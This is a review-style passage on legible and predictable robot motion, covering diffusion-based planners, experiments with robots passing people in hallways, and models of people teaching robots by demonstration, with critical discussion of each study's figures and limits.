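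Two trajectories are little evidence, and Wallkotter and colleagues didn't tune any of the scores to these scenes. Dragan and Srinivasa's score had predicted people's responses fairly well in tests of its own trajectories. Even so, a planner that raises a legibility score won't necessarily produce motion that people understand better. This matters for the newer planners described below, because their designers have so far checked the motion only against computed scores.

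### Choosing how legible to be

Some recent planners use a *diffusion model* to learn motion from examples. During training, the planner adds random noise to example trajectories and learns to remove it. To make a new trajectory, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by inputs such as the robot's goal. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 planner, uses this method to make motion as legible as possible.

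Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let the user choose a level of legibility, from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible. To train such a model, they need a legibility score for every example. They get it from an *information potential field*, which assumes that a hand heading for an object is likely to be close to it:

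P(position | goal) ∝ exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the real goal at each position. The potential is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is low where the hand's position makes the goal obvious. The program adds up the potential along the trajectory, giving more weight to early positions, and a lower total means a more legible trajectory.

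In the example with two objects and σ = 2, the real goal has a probability of 0.56 halfway along the straight path and 0.68 halfway along the bent one. The potential is 0.58 at the first point and 0.39 at the second. With the objects side by side, only the hand's sideways position matters, and the further right it goes, the more certain the real goal appears. The motion can therefore be exaggerated without limit, a problem that Dragan and Srinivasa had to solve with a cap. Shi and colleagues limit the exaggeration by training on curves that stay within set bounds. The field also ignores the hand's speed and starting point.

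Their method then has four steps, of which the last two train the two stages of the planner:

1. Generate many curves from the start to the goal. Keep a varied set by recording where each curve strays furthest from the straight line.
2. Rank the curves by legibility and rescale the ranks to run from −1 to 1.
3. Train a diffusion model to produce a rough path of eight points, given the start, the goal, the potential field and the desired level.
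4. Train another diffusion model to turn a rough path into the robot's actions.

Level 0 is the middle of the ranking. Shi and colleagues describe it as the most predictable motion, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that a curve in the middle takes a direct route.

They tested the planner in simulation by having it reach for one of two blocks. At level 1, it did about as well as Legibility Diffuser on a score based on distance from the wrong block. For one of the blocks in the three-dimensional version, it scored 3.88, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for a diffusion model that ignored legibility. All three always reached the right block.

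When Shi and colleagues raised the level from −1 to 1, the potential along the path fell steadily, as they intended. But they had used the same potential to label the training examples, so the result mainly shows that the model learned its labels. They did not test whether people could guess the robot's goal by watching it, but they plan to test the method with people later.

### Exaggerating only when it helps

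In the tea study, legible motion did not save people time when the cups were far apart, so a robot could save effort by exaggerating its motion only when its goal is ambiguous. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that does this.

They first trained an ordinary diffusion model on 200 simulated demonstrations. Without changing this model, they added two much smaller modules that adjust its output. One was trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. To choose between them, the program draws an ellipse that contains the robot and the goal and extends somewhat beyond the goal. The robot moves legibly if another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, and efficiently otherwise.

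The table gives average scores over 100 simulated runs of a task with two blocks. Separation measures how far the arm stays from the wrong block, especially early on, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. The researchers scaled both scores to range from 0 to 1 on the training data.

| Planner | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
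|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | **0.89** | 0.13 | **0.67** | 0.31 |
| Adaptive planner | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | **0.80** |

Legibility Diffuser exaggerates in both scenes and is very inefficient when the goal is ambiguous. The adaptive planner exaggerates less, and only where the ellipse indicates a need for it. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues combine the two measures into one score. In ambiguous scenes their planner gets 0.58, close to Legibility Diffuser's 0.61. In clear scenes it gets 0.74, compared with 0.43 for Legibility Diffuser and 0.61 for the ordinary model. However, the combined score rewards the switch that the planner was designed to make, because it gives more weight to separation when the blocks are close and to efficiency when they are far apart.

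The researchers also ran the planner on a real arm, but left tests of people's reactions for future work. Computing a movement took about five seconds on average, roughly as long as with the ordinary model. A person might well lose more time waiting for the robot to start than she gains by guessing its goal early. The ellipse also does not depend on where she is. Two blocks that are far apart on the table can look close together from the side, and the robot would then move efficiently when she needed the exaggeration.

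### Longer tasks and several observers

A robot can also make its goal clear by the order of its actions. A robot making tea rather than coffee, for example, could get out the tea bags before boiling the water, which both drinks need. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply legibility to such sequences of actions. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions so far. If these costs are 10 and 12.5, the ratio is 0.8. An exponential rule like the one in the noisily rational model then makes goals with higher ratios more probable.

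They point out that the observer may be wrong about what the robot can do or how it does it, so the robot has to plan with its own estimate of how she thinks it works. In tests on standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and the possible gain in legibility varied with the kind of problem. These results, too, come from a computed model of the observer.

When several people are watching, a movement that is clear to one may be confusing to another. Other researchers, for instance, have studied robot waiters whose customers want to know whether the food is coming to their table. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a region that she can see. Their planner scores how legible the path is to each observer, using only the part within her region, then adds up the scores, giving some observers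 more weight if necessary. An observer who never sees the robot adds nothing to the total, so paths that pass through everyone's view tend to score higher.

The combined score isn't smooth, so the planner can't follow its slope as Dragan and Srinivasa's program did. Instead, it tries random variations of the path and moves towards those that score better. Yammanuru and colleagues report, from its solutions to a set of example problems, that it can balance the observers' different views. The same mathematics can also make a robot's motion harder to read. Their planner assumes that the observers stay still, and they leave moving observers to future work.

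## A robot and a person meeting in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway has to get past it while still working out what it will do. She can usually tell where it is going, since a hallway has only two ends, but she also needs to know on which side it will pass. If they both move to the same side of the hallway, and then both switch to the other, they can end up face to face.

*Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) argued that a robot among pedestrians should make clear how it will avoid them, not where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, September 2026) compared these two kinds of legible motion on people walking towards a real robot, then repeated part of the test with distracted people. Mavrogiannis worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent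 test of the earlier method.

### Destination or passing side

Much of the earlier work on legible navigation is about making the robot's destination clear, as Dragan and Srinivasa did for a reaching arm. The arm had to bend its path to show which of two nearby objects it was reaching for, but in a corridor the robot's direction of travel already shows which end it is heading for.

Suppose cost is path length in metres and λ = 0.1. Once the robot has moved 10 cm towards the far end, going back would add 20 cm to its path, so an observer already gives the far end a probability of 0.88. No other path of the same length would make the destination clearer, so the most legible path is also the most predictable one, a straight line down the hallway.

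The walker can't tell from that line which side the robot will pass on. Suppose instead that the robot is heading for one of two points 5 m ahead, one half a metre to the left of the centre line and the other half a metre to the right. If it goes straight for a metre, the two points are still equally far away, and each has a probability of 0.50 of being the goal. If it drifts 30 cm to the right over that metre, the right-hand point is 7 cm nearer than the left-hand one, and its probability rises to 0.68.

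### Five rules for one robot

Goyal and colleagues used room dividers to build a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long in their laboratory, with an easel at each end. They asked 45 people to imagine that they were inspecting a factory and to walk back and forth, putting coloured stickers on the easels. A small wheeled robot, the Stretch 2, always travelled the opposite way, so it met the person head-on at each crossing. People set off when they heard a gong. Each person put up six stickers under each of five rules for the robot, and the order of the rules varied from person to person.

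The same type of controller ran the robot throughout. Twenty times a second, it predicted the person's path by assuming that she would keep her current speed and direction. It then scored 250 possible movements over the next three seconds for progress and safety, and used the scores to steer. Four of the rules added a bonus for legibility:

- *Destination.* The possible goals are the two ends of the hallway, and the robot gets the bonus for making clear which one it is heading for.
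- *Fixed side.* The possible goals are points to the left and right of the end of the hallway. The researchers assigned one at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- *Adaptive side.* The goals are the same two points, but the robot also infers from the person's movement which side she will probably take, and picks the other.
- *Social Momentum.* The robot gets the bonus for increasing the angular momentum that it and the person have together. When two people walk towards each other, this is proportional to the sideways gap between their paths, multiplied by the speed at which they are approaching. It is zero if they are on the same line, and otherwise its sign shows on which side they will pass. The robot reinforces whichever side is already emerging, so a slight lean by either of them grows into a clear pass.
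- *No legibility.* The robot gets no bonus but still avoids collisions.

### How attentive people responded

After each trial, people rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The last two columns of the table come from an analysis the researchers added after the experiment.

| Rule | Competence | Discomfort | Paths clear before passing | Robot's share of the avoiding |
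|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | **5.75** | 2.52 | **1.63 s** | **23%** |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | **2.30** | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated the robot as significantly more competent under Social Momentum and the adaptive rule than under the other three. The destination rule scored lowest, though not significantly lower than the robot with no legibility bonus. People also found the destination rule more mentally and physically demanding than Social Momentum or the adaptive rule. Some said the robot took the same path as they did.

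Goyal and colleagues also measured people's average acceleration, which is higher when they have to change speed or direction abruptly. Average acceleration was significantly lower under each of the three passing-side rules than under either of the other two. The amount of unnecessary turning in people's paths did not differ significantly.

People walked about as smoothly with the fixed rule as with the adaptive one, but they rated the fixed-rule robot no more competent than the robot with no bonus. One person complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Adapting to the person therefore seems to have improved people's opinion of the robot more than the smoothness of their walking.

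None of this shows directly that people understood the robot better. Their ratings of the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" didn't differ significantly between the rules. The wording may partly explain this, because the robot was always going to the other end of the hallway, and people could have agreed with the statement without knowing on which side it would pass.

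In the later analysis, the researchers looked for signs of understanding in people's movements. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current velocity. They then measured how long before the closest point this predicted distance reached 0.8 m and stayed above it. With Social Momentum, this happened 1.63 seconds before the closest point. At people's average speed of 1.11 m/s, the person and the robot together still had roughly 2.3 m of hallway to cover before they passed, compared with only about 40 cm when there was no legibility bonus.

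Goyal and colleagues take an earlier time as a sign that people worked out the robot's side sooner. But the robot can also create the gap by moving out of the way, even if the person has inferred nothing. To estimate how much of the avoiding each did, the researchers compared each change of velocity with what would have happened without it. People did at least three quarters of the avoiding under every rule, but the robot's share was highest under the rule with the earliest times and lowest under the rule with the latest. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a robot is easier to pass when it picks a side early more strongly than the claim that people read its intent from its motion.

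The destination rule may also have done badly, regardless of what people knew, because its bonus rewards the robot for heading straight for the end of the hallway, which discourages it from moving aside. This would explain why this robot did even less of the avoiding than the one with no bonus. A weaker bonus might have made the two rules almost identical.

The researchers tuned each version of the controller separately, and Social Momentum's bonus is on a different scale from the others. Social Momentum also produced the widest and earliest swerves. Its lead over the adaptive rule in the last two columns could come from stronger tuning rather than a better way of representing the passing side.

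People's habits about which side to pass on may also have influenced the results. Across the experiment, 69% of encounters ended with a pass on the same side. The figure was 81% under the destination rule and 76% with no legibility bonus, where the choice was mostly left to the person. Under the fixed rule it was only 51%, about what we would expect if people usually accepted the side the robot had been assigned. The fixed rule still led to smoother walking and earlier clearance than the destination rule or no bonus, so these habits can't fully explain the results. With Social Momentum and the adaptive rule, it is harder to separate the effect of a clear signal from the effect of leaving people the side they prefer.

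The participants were also young, with an average age of 22, and were recruited through university mailing lists. They said they were fairly familiar with robots. An older person who can't change direction quickly might benefit more from an early signal, or might find a wide swerve alarming.

### Distracted people

Goyal and colleagues use λ to represent inattention. In the earlier examples, a large λ meant that the observer expected careless movement. Here it means that she is hardly watching, but the noisily rational formula is the same in both cases.

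When the robot drifts 30 cm to the right, a very attentive person with λ = 0.02 gives the right-hand side a probability of 0.98. The probability falls to 0.68 with λ = 0.1 and to 0.52 with λ = 1. It approaches 0.50 as λ grows. The robot would have to move further aside to make its choice equally clear to a more distracted person.

A single λ describes distraction only crudely, because it weakens every signal all the time. Someone looking at her phone may learn nothing for two seconds, then look up and see at once where the robot is. The researchers leave it to future work to test different values of λ and robots that estimate it as they go. Their second experiment tested how distracted people respond to the robot, but not whether this formula describes those people.

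For that experiment, the researchers recruited 45 new people, average age 24, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while walking. They encountered the robot under Social Momentum, the adaptive rule and no legibility. The researchers reused the first experiment's results as the undistracted comparison, so they didn't randomly assign people to be distracted or not.

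The task did occupy people. Those doing it rated the mental demand at 8.6 on a 21-point scale and walked at 0.96 m/s, compared with 4.1 and 1.11 m/s for the attentive group. But 91% of them answered every question correctly, so the task may not have been very hard. The robot also never went faster than 0.33 m/s, about a third of their walking speed. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could probably concentrate on the phone without worrying about a collision.

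People again accelerated less under the two legible rules, although only the difference between Social Momentum and no legibility was significant. Among distracted people, this difference grew from 0.12 m/s² at slower walking speeds to 0.25 m/s² at faster ones. The overall test of whether speed and distraction together changed the effect was not significant, so this pattern is only suggestive.

But their ratings did not differ significantly between the rules on any question. The scores for competence and discomfort also varied less than in the first experiment, perhaps because people paid too little attention to the robot to form much of an opinion. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may respond to movement at the edge of their attention without noticing that it helps them, though a simpler explanation is that the robot got out of their way.

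The researchers predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any rule on any measure. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that the effects were equal.

The later analysis produced a similar ranking to the first experiment. The paths became clear 2.35 seconds before the closest point under Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds under the adaptive rule and 0.81 seconds with no legibility bonus. All three times are longer than for attentive people. Slower walking explains only part of the difference, because at the distracted group's speed, the 2.3 m of hallway left under Social Momentum would have taken only about 1.8 seconds to cover. Listening to a recording is unlikely to have helped anyone read the robot's intent. The robot did slightly more of the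 avoiding than before, and distracted people may also have kept more steadily to one side. Either would lengthen these times even if people were no better at inferring the robot's intent, which is another reason not to treat the times as a direct measure of understanding.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had volunteers meet a robot one at a time and compared their reported comfort with measures of movement, such as the smallest distance between person and robot. Most of the correlations were significant but only moderate, so a designer who wants people to feel at ease as well as walk smoothly would need to test both.

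### When the person doesn't react at all

Some people will not notice the robot at all. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a controller for a person who walks straight at the robot and never reacts. It keeps a number *z* for the robot's preferred side, positive for left and negative for right. If the robot has no initial bias, the number changes at the rate

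−*dz* + *u* tanh(*αz*)

The first term pulls the preference back to zero, and the second strengthens an existing preference. *d* and *α* are fixed, while *u* represents the robot's attention to the person and rises as she approaches. When *z* is close to zero, tanh(*αz*) is almost equal to *αz*, so once *u* exceeds *d*/*α*, even a slight preference for one side grows until the robot has clearly chosen that side.

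Cathcart and colleagues prove that the robot can't stay undecided about which side to pass on, even if neither is better. The robot needs only the person's position and direction, and doesn't have to predict how she will respond. They tested the robot with people who moved left, moved right or acted as if unaware of it. Another setting controls how sharply the robot turns away from its direct path. A sharper turn makes a successful pass more reliable but takes the robot further out of its way.

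### Conventions and unnecessary signals

A robot could also make clear which side it will pass on by always following the local convention. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, showed 166 online participants four videos of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, coming round a corner and passing someone in a hallway 1.5 m wide. In one video, the robot kept to the right, moved slowly and pointed its arm where it was going. In each of the other three, it left out one of these behaviours.

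People ranked the complete version best and the version that didn't keep right worst. They even thought the version that didn't keep right was less safe than one that moved at 1.3 m/s instead of 0.5. Leaving out the arm gesture lowered the ranking less. Ikeda and colleagues conclude that social norms matter more than legibility, but keeping right also shows where the robot will pass. Without that rule, Spot walked down the middle of a narrow hallway towards the other person. The ranking fits Goyal and colleagues' results fairly well, since in both studies people preferred a robot that moved aside to one that stayed in their path.

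A robot doesn't need to signal which side it will pass on if it and the person would miss each other anyway. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) treats the spaces to the left and right of a person as two goals that move with her. Its planner favours legible motion while both sides seem about equally likely, and predictable motion once one side is clear. It was tested in simulation on a person who walked straight ahead and ignored the robot. When the two were on a collision course, the robot signalled its side early under both this planner and Social Momentum. When they would have missed each other anyway, the robot went straight under the new planner but still swerved under Social Momentum. Goyal and colleagues tested only head-on encounters, where an early signal is most useful.

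Sometimes people do want to know the robot's destination. In *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024), a simulated robot waiter approaches one of two people in a restaurant. Its planner makes the path differ more from the one it would take to the other person, counting only the parts the intended customer can see. The researchers showed 132 people videos of the robot and asked whom it was approaching. After each of the first two quarters of the path, correct answers were significantly more common with the legible planner than with an ordinary one. By the third quarter there was no significant difference, because the robot's destination had become fairly obvious with either planner.

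## Showing a task compared with doing it

People also change how they move when they know someone is watching. A cook making dinner washes her hands after touching raw chicken. If she is teaching a beginner, she might make sure he sees her wash them thoroughly, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish *doing*, which means performing a task for its own reward, from *showing*, which means performing it so that a watcher learns what the reward is.

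Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task, as the taxi drivers were. But someone who demonstrates a task to a robot knows that it is learning from her, so she will probably try to help it learn.

### A teacher who predicts what a learner will infer

Ho and colleagues build their model of showing in three steps:

1. *Doing.* An agent knows the reward and chooses each action by the noisily rational rule, according to the total reward it can expect if it acts optimally afterwards. Multiplying the probabilities of its actions gives the probability of a whole trajectory.
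2. *Observing.* An observer assumes that the agent is doing, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the trajectory. All the possible rewards start out equally likely.
3. *Showing.* A teacher works out what that observer would believe after each trajectory, and favours trajectories that would lead the observer to the true reward.

As a formula, the third step is

P(trajectory | showing) ∝ P(true reward | trajectory)^α

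where the probability on the right is the observer's. The parameter α measures how strongly the teacher optimises. At α = 0 she picks trajectories at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the most informative one. It is separate from λ, which describes how careless the observer expects a doer to be.

The formula comes from earlier models of teaching by example. Someone drawing even numbers at random from a fixed list, with repeats allowed, would be equally likely to get {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. But a learner who saw the first set would probably think the concept was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher would choose the second to teach "even numbers".

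### Two paths to the same goal

One example uses a grid three squares wide and two high. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the possible goals, X and Y, are in the top left and top right corners. The agent can reach X in two moves by the outer path (left, then up) or the inner path (up, then left). Only two-move paths that end at a goal count.

An agent that wants X has no reason to prefer either path, so suppose it takes each with probability 0.45. An agent that wants Y should end up at X only by mistake. Going up is a sensible first move towards Y, so this agent can take the inner path to X by making only one mistake, whereas the outer path starts with a move away from Y. Suppose it takes the inner path with probability 0.08 and the outer path with probability 0.02.

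After seeing the outer path, the observer's belief in X is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02), or 0.96. After seeing the inner path, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.08), or 0.85. She would have to see the inner path twice to become more confident than she is after seeing the outer path once. The table shows what a teacher does when the goal is X.

| α | Outer path to X | Inner path to X | Either path to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
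| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

A doer is equally likely to take either path to X, but a teacher with α = 10 takes the outer one about 77% of the time. Ho and colleagues prove that the teacher always prefers the outer path in this grid if a doer heading for X is at least as likely to take it as the inner path, and a doer heading for Y is more likely to take the inner path.

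The reasoning is much the same as for the robot arm that swings away from the wrong object. One difference is that the arm's observer judged its goal only from the current position of its hand, so she would have learned nothing from a loop that brought the hand back to the same place. In Ho and colleagues' model, every step counts as evidence. Suppose an agent heading for X is twice as likely to step up as one heading for Y, and both are equally likely to step back down. Going up and down three times then makes the evidence 8 to 1 in favor of X. The model therefore predicts that teachers will sometimes loop, provided that the penalty for extra steps is small.

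Loops also make the number of possible trajectories infinite. Ho and colleagues therefore set a maximum length and leave out any trajectory that a doer would be extremely unlikely to take under any possible reward. This limits how strange a demonstration can be, much as the cap on cost limited the arm's exaggeration.

The table also shows a flaw in the formula. With α = 1, the teacher walks to the wrong goal about 10% of the time, because the formula gives her no reward for reaching the right one. A later version of the model corrects this.

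### Showing where the goal is

To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online, of whom 59 provided complete data. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told them which goal had the reward, but paid one group for reaching it and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The partner didn't know where the reward was.

One goal was upward and to the right. People could go right first, which at the start looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner, or go up first, which made the real goal clearer. For this goal and one other, the showing group entered from the side that the model associates with showing on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group (p < 0.001).

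People therefore tried to be clear even though reaching the goal was already enough to identify it. But the showing group chose the clearer approach only about 61% of the time.

The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner, but the showing group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the doing group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people were trying to show that they were moving directly towards the goal. A zigzag is the closest route to a diagonal on a grid, but the model treats all routes of the same length as equally direct. The researchers ran this test only after noticing the pattern in the data, so its result is weaker evidence than the one they had predicted.

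### Showing which tiles are safe

If a learner will face exactly the same task, a teacher can do it efficiently and let him copy her. Showing is more useful when he has to apply what he learns somewhere else. In the second experiment, people moved across a grid of white, orange, purple and cyan tiles to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe, but each of the other three colours could be safe or lose them 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rewards.

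After some practice, 58 people with complete data crossed the grid knowing which colours were safe. Half just earned points, while the other half also earned whatever a partner would win on a different grid after watching them.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
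| Tiles revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant at p < 0.01. People in the showing group passed through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. Some recorded trajectories were more than 25 steps long.

Acting more randomly would also make people revisit tiles. But the teaching model fitted the showing group's behaviour better than the doing model did, even when the researchers allowed the doing model a lot of noise. The doing model fitted the doing group's behaviour better.

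The two groups earned about the same number of points. That isn't surprising, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. A person guiding a robot's arm would probably make fewer detours, because each one takes time and effort.

### Why a literal learner still benefits

Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the rewards that make the observed behaviour most probable. The algorithm assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task, but it recovered the true rewards more accurately when they were showing it. This held for both people's trajectories and the model's.

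This makes sense because the model's teacher is trying to inform an observer who assumes she is only doing the task, and the algorithm is fairly similar to that observer. A doer who goes straight to the goal over white tiles reveals nothing about orange ones. A teacher who crosses an orange tile when she could have avoided it gives good evidence that the tile is safe, whether or not the learner knows she is teaching.

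The researchers also helped the algorithm by preventing it from giving a positive reward to any tile except the goal. To see why this matters, suppose a teacher takes a detour across three orange tiles, the extra distance costs 1 unit, and λ = 1. The table shows how likely a doer would be to take the detour instead of the direct route.

| Reward for each orange tile | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|
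| −2 (dangerous) | 0.1% |
| 0 (safe) | 27% |
| +2 (desirable) | 99% |

The teacher wanted to convey that orange tiles are safe, and the detour is about 300 times as likely if they are safe as if they are dangerous. But it is even more likely if they are desirable. An algorithm that can assign any reward to orange tiles would keep raising it, because each increase makes the detour more likely. If the reward is capped at zero, the algorithm stops at zero, which correctly represents the tiles as safe.

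Without that ceiling, a robot could learn false preferences from loops and detours. It might go out of its way to cross orange tiles, or circle on them instead of heading for the goal. So the experiment supports using demonstrations from people who are trying to teach, but only when the learner already knows which features can't be attractive in themselves. A learner that expects teaching could also avoid the mistake by recognising why the teacher took the detour.

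Behavioural cloning wouldn't infer a false preference from a loop, but it might learn to make the loop itself.

### Taking risks to make a point

A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, but he also wants the shoes tied. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) adds this second aim to the model. The demonstrator plans one step at a time, predicting how each action will change the world and the observer's beliefs, and weighs the points she earns against what the observer learns. This removes her incentive to walk to the wrong goal.

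They fitted the new model to the behaviour of the same 58 people who had crossed the coloured tiles. Adding the observer's beliefs greatly improved the fit for the showing group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not significantly for the doing group (p = 0.15).

Other people then watched these demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling the observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate also raised these odds, but only by a factor of 1.14.

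In a new experiment, 80 people crossed a grid on which they lost 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them two squares instead of one, which could take them over a red tile. Strong jumpers carried them two squares three times in four, and weak ones one time in four. Everyone knew which kind they had, and the showing group had to convey it to a partner.

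A jump over a red tile reveals what the demonstrator expects, even if it fails. Suppose she could avoid the tile with a four-step detour. The jump has an expected loss of 2.5 points with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones. With λ = 1, a doer would jump 82% of the time with strong jumpers but only 3% with weak ones. If she tries and lands on the tile, an observer who considers only the outcome will favour weak jumpers by 3 to 1, but one who also considers why she tried will favour strong jumpers by about 9 to 1.

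People in the showing group jumped more often, by about 0.7 jumps per round, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high as in the doing group. Ho and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator whose observer looks only at outcomes, and it made extra jumps but not extra risky ones. This difference is good evidence that teachers count on observers to think about their intentions. The experiment also shows that people will accept some loss to teach, which the earlier experiment couldn't show because its detours had no penalty.

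The new model also fitted the doing group's actions significantly better than ordinary planning did, although nobody had asked that group to teach. The improvement was much smaller than for the showing group, but it suggests that the model also captures something other than teaching.

When 320 new people watched these rounds, their odds of correctly judging the jumpers' strength were 2.31 times as high after showing as after doing. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate made no detectable difference this time.

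The researchers had told all these teachers what the observer needed to know, which made their job easier. The model also assumes that a teacher can predict exactly how the observer's beliefs will change. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, acknowledge that teachers can rarely do this, and that uncertainty about the observer might change how they demonstrate.

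### Demonstrations that leave something out

Guiding a robot arm takes skill, unlike moving a circle around a grid. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. She would also like the robot to stay away from her laptop, but she can't attend to everything at once, so the arm's distance from it varies. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational will conclude that she doesn't care about the laptop.

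In the usual model, one noise parameter covers the whole task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own parameter β, which is in effect 1/λ for that feature and measures how carefully the person attended to it. As with the taxi drivers' left turns, we can infer only the product of β and the feature's true weight from the demonstrations, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't help us tell whether the person didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

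Their robot looks for features that may have received too little attention, and asks about them:

1. Measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated agents that either optimise the feature or ignore it, since a normal amount of variation for one feature may be a lot for another.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation. A language model helps by estimating which features people are likely to care about in this task.
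4. Tell the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and ask for new demonstrations with that in mind.
5. Learn from both sets of demonstrations, giving each more weight on the features that the person was attending to.

In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions led to significantly more accurate rewards than random questions or collecting more data. People also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing the explanation than after watching the robot's behaviour or getting no guidance.

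The method treats variation as a sign of neglect, but a teacher may also vary something deliberately to show that it doesn't matter, as people did in the coloured-tile experiment by crossing several safe colours. The robot might then waste some of her time by asking about a feature she had already dealt with. It could make a more serious mistake if the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, because the distance would vary little and the robot might think that she had controlled it carefully.

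Clumsy movement can also make a demonstration less useful. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that novices who operate robots remotely often complete the task, but with inefficient movements and repeated corrections. Its system assesses each attempt and gives advice immediately afterwards. In a pilot with three novices, the only one who received this feedback improved faster than the other two, but that could easily have been due to that person's ability.

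### Coaching the teacher

People also find it hard to divide a task into parts that a robot can reuse. In *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots* (Moorman, Singh and colleagues, 2023), 28 people taught a robot arm to mix soil for plants. If someone demonstrates adding a scoop of sand and a scoop of manure as a single action, the robot can later make only multiples of that mixture. If they teach picking up and pouring as separate actions for each material, the robot can make any mixture, even after someone moves the buckets.

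Only 10 of the 28 people divided the task up at all without prompting. In a second experiment with 24 people, the researchers tried written instructions, an expert's demonstration of a similar task and a demonstration of how to fix mistakes. Only a video of an expert teaching the same task led everyone to produce a suitable set of actions. Providing such a video for every chore in every home isn't practical. But in a third experiment, people practised on several different tasks and saw an expert's solution after each one. They then taught a new task as well as people who had seen the expert's video for it.

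In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) trained 20 novices to teach a robot by rating movements instead of demonstrating them. The novices used a slider to rate how good each of eight movements was, and during training half of them saw the ideal rating next to their own. Seeing the ideal rating improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they had practised, reaching a point, and by 70% on an unpractised skill, reaching a line.

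The ideal ratings came from a formula that penalises large movements and distance from the target. Some were surprising, since a movement that reached the target in one big step got the lowest rating of all. People therefore learned, in part, the researchers' formula, which was much the same for both skills. The 70% figure shows that they could apply it to a similar task, but not that they would be better at teaching a robot to fold laundry.

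A robot can also coach people while they teach it. In *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026), 48 novices moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to set a table and mix soil. All of them could replay the movements on the real robot. One group also received comments from a language model, mainly on how they had divided up the task. A second wore a headset that showed an animated robot performing what they had taught, including with several objects at once. A third had both, and the fourth had neither.

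| Feedback | Share of the tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Both | **56%** |
| Headset only | 32% |
| Language model only | 31% |
| Neither | 19% |

Across all tasks, the group with both the headset and the language model did significantly better than each of the other groups. On tasks that people hadn't seen while teaching, its lead was significant only over the group with neither. On new layouts, its lead was significant only over that group and the group with just the language model. People who had both were also better at predicting what the robot would manage to do than those who had neither. But they spent significantly longer teaching than the groups with just the headset or neither.

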